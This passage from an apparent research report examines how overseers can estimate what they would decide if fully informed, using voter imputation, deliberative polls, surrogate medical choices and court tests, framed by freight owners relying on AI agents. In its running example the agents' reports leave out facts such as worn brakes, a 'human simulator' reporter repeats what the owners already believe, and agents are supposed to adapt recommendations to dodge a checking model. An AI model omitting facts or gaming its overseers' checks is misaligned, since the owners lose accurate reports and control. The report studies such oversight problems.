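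The correlation is even higher for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation would arise even if the models reasoned separately, because an event that surprises everybody makes every forecast wrong in the same direction. But surprises affect human forecasters too, so their lower correlation suggests that surprise is not the whole explanation.

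None of these figures measures omissions from company reports, but a medical test, *ClinEdge* (2026), comes closer. It gave seven AI systems 32 unusual patient cases, and all seven failed the same 11. On one hip X-ray, they all missed the same second fracture, so a doctor who consulted all seven would have received seven reports that omitted it. The systems would probably fail together less often on routine cases, but unusual facts are the ones the freight owners most need.

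Shared habits of description can cause such failures. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) looked for science questions on which a whole panel of models agreed on a wrong answer. It found six among 198, and four of these turned out to be genuine errors. In each of the four, the models relied on the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity of heat per mole when the question called for something else. Models trained on similar business records might all accept "scheduling delay" as an ordinary entry without checking what it covers.

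Panels of identical models have a further weakness. In the AI panels that Carro and colleagues assembled from copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up the right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8% of the time.

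For the freight owners, a shared log is a bigger problem than shared training, because two AI systems that read only the log will both miss whatever it omits. The owners would gain more by giving the systems different sources than by buying different models. One system could read the agents' logs while another, with no access to those logs, reads roadside inspection reports and the old contractor's job sheets. If the two systems disagreed, their disagreement could reveal the worn brakes, and the owners would know which job sheet to ask the mechanics about.

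### What a model knows and what it reports

Sometimes an AI system already has the missing information and doesn't report it. Suppose the freight agents' model has inferred from brake sensor readings that a truck's pads are worn, but the log lists the truck as having passed its inspection. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

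The owners could try to train a reporter, a system that answers questions about what the agents' model has worked out. They would ask questions they can check, such as whether a truck is in the yard, and reward correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the two kinds of reporter that this might produce. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see.

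A direct translator and a human simulator both answer correctly whenever the owners' own conclusion would be correct, so rewards on those questions cannot favor the translator. Asked about the truck with worn pads, the translator reports the wear, while the simulator reports that the truck passed its inspection, because owners who had read the log would believe so. If the owners train on questions about that truck and mark the answers by the log, they penalize the translator for telling the truth. A direct translator could give the owners a part of F that the agents' reports left out, whereas a human simulator would only repeat what they already believed from R(F).

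Some evidence suggests that models contain knowledge worth extracting. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reviews earlier research which found that models can often estimate whether their own answers are right. Other researchers examined the numbers inside a model as it processed statements and, without using labels, found patterns that separated true statements from false ones. Someone could use such a pattern to learn what a model knows without relying on what it writes. However, the pattern might track what most people believe instead of what is true, and the two can't be distinguished on questions where most people are right.

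*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it which kind applies, and later asking it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model will generalize from these evaluators to an ideal one, which nobody could supply in training. But it might learn to imitate a slightly better-informed human, who would still believe the log.

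The freight owners can test for this on a small scale. The engineer could measure the pads on a few trucks whose sensors indicate wear but that are logged as "passed", and keep her measurements out of every system the agents can read. If the reporter describes those trucks as sound, it either lacks the information in the sensor readings or is simulating the owners. As with her random checks, the secrecy keeps the reporter from being accurate only about the trucks she has measured.

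## Estimating an informed verdict without informing the principal

An engineer who measures the brakes makes the owners better informed. Other methods leave people uninformed and estimate what they would decide if they knew more. Political scientists do this for voters, relatives do it for unconscious patients, and courts do it for patients whose surgeons failed to warn them. The freight owners might like such a method because a model of their informed selves could vote on the maintenance contract, which would spare them the reading.

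Nobody who uses these methods has the whole of F. Each method puts something measurable in its place, and somebody has to choose what.

### Predicting how better-informed voters would vote

Statistical imputation estimates a person's unknown answer from the known answers of similar people. *Uninformed votes* (Bartels, 1996) used it to estimate how Americans would have voted in presidential elections if they had all been fully informed. *As We Like It* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen, 2023) describes the usual steps. Researchers first give each person in a survey a knowledge score, typically based on factual questions such as which office a named politician holds. They then fit a model of how votes vary with knowledge among people of similar age, sex, income and education. Finally, they raise everyone's score to the maximum, leave everything else unchanged, and use the model to predict the votes again.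 They call the gap between the predicted and actual results an information effect.

Suppose a survey asks 100 retired people and 100 students about a new tax:

| | Know little | Know a lot | Actual support | Predicted support if all knew a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired people | 80, of whom 60% are in favor | 20, of whom 40% are in favor | 56% | 40% |
| Students | 50, of whom 30% are in favor | 50, of whom 50% are in favor | 40% | 50% |
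| Everyone | | | 48% | 45% |

Support among the less informed moves by 20 points in both groups, but in opposite directions, so the total moves by only 3.

Bartels found something similar in the six elections from 1972 to 1992. Individual voters deviated from their predicted informed choice by about 10 percentage points on average. In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels later placed these actual votes about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. The national results differed from the fully informed ones by an average of three points, and incumbents generally did better than they would have with informed voters. Individual errors therefore largely canceled out, but not completely, because many voters made the same ones.

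In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied imputation to policy questions in American surveys from 1988 and 1992. He concluded that opinion polls often misrepresent the public, partly because some social groups know much more about politics than others.

The largest recent estimate concerns the 2016 British referendum, in which 51.9% voted to leave the European Union. Using a 2017 survey of 2,067 people, Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen estimated that support for leaving would be 41.3% in a fully informed electorate, or 42.2% when they also accounted for which party people supported. This shift of about 10 points reverses the result and is unusually large, since earlier studies of elections in several countries had mostly found effects of 2 to 5 points.

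"Fully informed" here means only answering six questions about politics correctly, which 26% of the sample did. The researchers who wrote the questions decided what counted as full information, and such questions measure general political knowledge rather than knowledge of trade rules or fishing quotas. Bartels used an even rougher substitute, the interviewer's impression of how well informed each person was.

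People with high scores may also be wrong about important facts. Bartels cites a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said inflation had risen under President Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Such mistakes are often most common among generally well-informed people, because following politics closely also exposes them to their own side's claims. Raising everyone to the top score could spread those mistakes.

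A harder problem is that political knowledge isn't randomly distributed. Someone who can name the foreign minister may also be more interested in politics, more trusting of institutions or more patient with long articles, and any of these might affect her vote. The model compares her with less knowledgeable people of the same age and income, but it can't adjust for differences that the survey didn't measure. Part of the predicted shift may therefore come from those differences rather than from knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen state their causal assumptions openly, which makes them easier to dispute, but the assumptions could still be false.

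The model also does not predict what would happen if somebody told voters the facts, and Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen accept that people might refuse to believe them. They offer the estimate as a warning to politicians who claim to know the will of the people, which they define as what people would prefer if they were informed. That definition is close to E(V, F). A result that moves by 10 points is a good reason to doubt that the recorded vote matches E(V, F), but a much weaker reason to announce the opposite verdict.

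The freight owners pose a further difficulty. Three people are too few for this comparison, so suppose the same AI agents run 300 freight companies and somebody surveys all the owners. If the knowledge test covers costs, routes and delays, the owners who have read the agents' reports most carefully will score highest. A model that raised everyone's knowledge score to their level would predict the verdict of owners who had memorized R(F).

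### Informing a sample of people

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling, which measures informed opinion instead of predicting it statistically. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, inform some of those people, and survey them again. The new answers are meant to show what the whole public would think with more information and more thought.

*Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first such poll, on crime, held in Manchester in 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 people, and 301 of them accepted an invitation to spend a weekend discussing the subject. They received a briefing booklet in advance, talked in small groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts and members of Parliament from the three main parties.

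Average opinion shifted by a statistically significant amount on 35 of 52 questions. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19. Average support for the death penalty barely changed, from 3.80 to 3.79, but only 58% of participants gave the same answer both times. As with imputation, the aggregate can stay stable while many individual opinions change.

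The participants learned about the subject. Half of them knew before the event that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe, and 80% knew afterward. Luskin and colleagues also checked whether people had merely gone along with their discussion groups. If they had, opinion within the groups should have become more uniform, but it did so in only 53% of cases. Participants who knew more at the end had changed their opinions more on four of the five topics, while the group's initial opinion had a detectable independent influence on two.

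This evidence shares a weakness with imputation. The people who knew the most at the end of the weekend may already have been more attentive or open-minded, so knowledge and opinion change could be correlated without one causing the other. The Manchester poll also had no randomly assigned control group. An experiment summarized by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, handled this better by having some participants discuss an airport first and others discuss sharing tax revenue first. Halfway through, opinions on revenue sharing had shifted dramatically among those who had discussed it and had not changed among those who hadn't. The discussions therefore caused the shift, but the experiment doesn't show whether the facts, the arguments or the company of other participants produced it. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*,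 found that participants became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change than a control group. He considered five possible mechanisms, but the cause remained unclear.

In a deliberative poll, a briefing booklet and a weekend of questions substitute for F. For a poll on crime in Manchester, *The Independent*, a newspaper, drafted the booklet and supplied the moderators, with help from a foundation experienced in public discussions. No one on trial for a crime was involved in this work. Other polls are closer to the freight owners' situation. Regulated electric utilities sponsored eight regional polls in the United States, most of them in Texas, on how to meet future energy needs. Those polls followed the same general design, and a sponsor need not control the briefing. But a utility that prefers a particular power plant has an obvious interest in what participants read, and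 participants who read balanced arguments about two plants would not learn from them that a third had been left out.

*Deliberative Distortions*, which draws on 21 of these polls, examines the concern that the discussions may move people away from the opinions they would hold with unlimited information and thought. Researchers can measure whether a group has become more extreme or more uniform, but not how far it is from the opinion it would hold with unlimited information, because no group has ever had unlimited information.

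### When the two estimates agree

Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared imputation with deliberative polling on the same respondents. The two methods gave broadly similar results, which Sturgis takes as some support for both. In both, knowledge strongly affected individual opinions, but the overall shift was usually modest because individual changes canceled out. On a significant minority of issues, the overall shift was substantial.

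That is reasonable, since the methods could easily have disagreed. Imputation normally raises people's general political knowledge. The Manchester weekend hardly affected that knowledge. The average score on general political questions slipped from 50.3% to 48.8%, while the score on questions about the legal system rose from 53.3% to 71.4%. If two different ways of making people "informed" lead to similar opinions, the result depends less on one arbitrary quiz.

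But if both methods lacked the same fact, their agreement would not reveal the omission, as with two informants who read the same log. Political facts usually have many sources, so such a gap is unlikely to last. At the freight company, it could persist because the agents could supply both the background knowledge and the booklet.

### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient can't decide for herself, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted. Researchers test these surrogates on patients who can still answer. They describe a hypothetical illness, ask the patient which treatments she would accept, and separately ask the surrogate to guess her answer. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of this kind, with nearly 20,000 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role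 or had already talked with them about treatment.

Written instructions may not help much either. In a trial published in 2001, Peter Ditto and colleagues had some surrogates read an advance directive, a document stating the patient's wishes, and had others also discuss it with the patient. None of these approaches made the surrogates' guesses significantly more accurate. One reason may be that surrogates tend to guess what they would want themselves.

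If people who know a patient well are wrong about a third of the time, a statistical rule might do as well. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very simple one in 2007. It predicted that patients would want a treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward. The rule matched patients' answers about as often as surrogates did, although it took no account of who the patient was. A better rule could also use age, religion and experience of illness. It would still make the same prediction for two patients who shared those characteristics, even if one of them had always insisted on being different from similar people.

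In 2024 Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a more personal predictor, a language model trained on data such as the patient's own emails, social media posts and earlier medical decisions. They had not tested it on patients. Such a model might pick up a stubbornness that no survey records, but it would also pick up the patient's mistakes. Suppose a woman once wrote to her sister that she would never go on a ventilator because she believed nobody comes off one. A model trained on her emails would predict that she would refuse, and it would be right if nobody corrected her belief before asking.

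The accuracy figures for surrogates have the same limitation. In those studies, the researchers write a paragraph or two about an illness, and this stands in for full information. If the woman refuses the ventilator after reading it, a surrogate who correctly predicts that she would accept it after talking to an intensive care doctor counts as wrong. A score of 68% therefore measures how well relatives predict a lightly informed choice, and they might do better or worse at predicting an informed one.

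### What a patient would have chosen if warned

If a surgeon failed to mention a risk and the patient then suffered it, a patient who sues usually has to show that a warning would have changed their decision. By then it is too late to give the warning, so the court has to estimate the patient's informed verdict.

*Canterbury v. Spence*, a 1972 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned a 19-year-old who became partly paralyzed after a back operation. His surgeon had not told him about the risk of paralysis, which the surgeon put at about 1%. The court held that the test was what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided if suitably informed. It allowed the patient's own testimony as evidence but did not let it decide the question, because a patient who is already paralyzed can hardly say how a 1% risk would have looked beforehand and has a stake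 in the lawsuit.

In the report's notation, that test replaces the patient's V with a reasonable person's. This protects surgeons from hindsight, but it can fail patients with unusual values. A singer, for example, may refuse an operation because of a tiny risk to her voice that most people would accept. The Supreme Court of Oklahoma objected to the test on these grounds in *Scott v. Bradford* in 1979 and asked instead what the particular patient would have done. It reasoned that under the reasonable-person test, patients who would have refused unreasonably lose their right to decide for themselves.

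In *Reibl v. Hughes* (1980), Canada's Supreme Court took a middle course by asking what a reasonable person in the patient's particular circumstances would have decided. The patient had a stroke after surgery on an artery in his neck, about a year and a half before he would have qualified for a pension. The court found that a reasonable man in that position would have postponed the operation, which wasn't urgent. An average of all patients would miss a fact like the pension, which does not depend on the patient's memory of what he felt.

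A law in the Australian state of New South Wales gives even less weight to the patient's own testimony. Courts there have to decide what the particular patient would have done, but they may not consider anything the patient said about it after the injury unless it hurts the patient's own case. Judges have to rely on other evidence, such as how anxious the patient was beforehand, what else she had refused and how badly she needed the treatment.

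These courts keep what the patient knew, add the warning that the surgeon left out, and ask whether the decision would have changed. The patient's lawyers choose which omission to complain about, and a judge or jury decides what difference the warning would have made. This is much easier than attempting E(V, F), which requires imagining full information, but it works only once somebody has discovered the omission. In a civil case, a finding that the patient would more probably than not have refused can justify compensation, but a finding no more certain than that would be weak support for operating on someone without asking.

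The freight owners could use the same method after their engineer found the nine refusals, by asking whether those refusals would have changed their vote on the maintenance contract. Their answer could be checked against other evidence, such as their decision two years earlier to reject a cheaper contractor over its poor safety record. An average freight owner would be a poor substitute, since there are only three owners and each one's past decisions can be looked up.

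### A model of the owners' approvals

Suppose the agents offer to save the owners some work. They train a model on past proposals, the report the owners read on each one, and the owners' votes. The model predicts new votes so well that the owners let it vote for them.

The model has learned E(V, R(F)), because every vote in its training data followed one of the agents' reports. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, the owners approved whatever the agents recommended, and half of those approvals were mistakes. A model trained on such records will learn to do the same, so it will predict all 100 of the owners' votes correctly but match only 70 of their fully informed verdicts.

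Testing the model on votes held back from training would not reveal the error, since those votes followed the same kind of report. A more capable model wouldn't help either, because this model already predicts the votes perfectly and the votes are the wrong thing to predict.

Real models are less accurate about individuals, though researchers have made progress. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. It matched their answers 85% as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues obtained a much weaker result with "digital twins", models of particular people built from long questionnaires. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers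 and the people's averaged only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the twins reflect how people differ but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer.

The two results probably differ partly because of what each team asked. Predicting answers to familiar survey questions is easier than predicting how somebody will behave in a new experiment, and judging a new maintenance contract is more like the experiment. Models have also improved since then. But both teams compared the predictions with answers people gave based on what they already knew, so neither result shows how well a model can predict what someone would say after learning more.

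The owners could instead tell the model to answer as they would if they knew everything. This might help a little, because the model's training text may include facts about trucking that the owners don't know, such as that very low maintenance bids often mean skipped inspections. The model could then estimate the verdict of owners who had read the agents' report and knew the industry well. It would still lack the reason mechanics at this depot held back a truck nine times, because the instruction doesn't supply it.

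### Records that would teach the right verdict

A model can learn to predict informed verdicts only from cases in which somebody gave one. Deliberative polling informs a sample of people instead of the whole population. The freight company has too few owners to sample, but it could inform them about a sample of decisions and train the model on their verdicts.

Suppose the owners draw 40 of the agents' recommendations at random and vote on the two-page reports as usual. The engineer then investigates each proposal without using the logs, and the owners vote again after reading her findings. If half of the recommendations are bad, as in the earlier example, about 20 of the 40 votes will change. With exactly 20 changes, the owners could be roughly 95% confident that they would reverse between 35% and 65% of such approvals if they had an engineer's file on every one. The file still contains less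 information than F, but the agents did not write it.

The sample has to be random. If the owners investigated only after accidents, nearly every file would describe a bad contractor, and a model trained on them would be too quick to refuse. If the agents suggested which proposals to investigate, the model might be too quick to approve. It would also be sensible for the owners to judge some proposals from the engineer's file alone, because people who have just voted for something may be reluctant to change their minds.

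Forty pairs of votes would correct the model's prediction target but not its inputs. If its only input is the agents' recommendation, it will give every recommended proposal a one-half chance of being bad. So the model also needs information from an independent channel, and the owners must be able to get this information for every proposal, including those the engineer never visits.

Roadside inspections might help predict which contractors are bad. Suppose that 16 of the 20 bad contractors in the sample had failed one in the past year, and only 2 of the 20 good ones had. A contractor that had failed an inspection would then have a 16 in 18 (89%) chance of being bad, and one that had not would have a 4 in 22 (18%) chance. The owners could refuse most of the first group and send the engineer to the more expensive contracts in the second. They would need to repeat the exercise the following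 year with a new random sample, because agents that knew how the model worked could start recommending contractors whose bad trucks never used the inspected roads.
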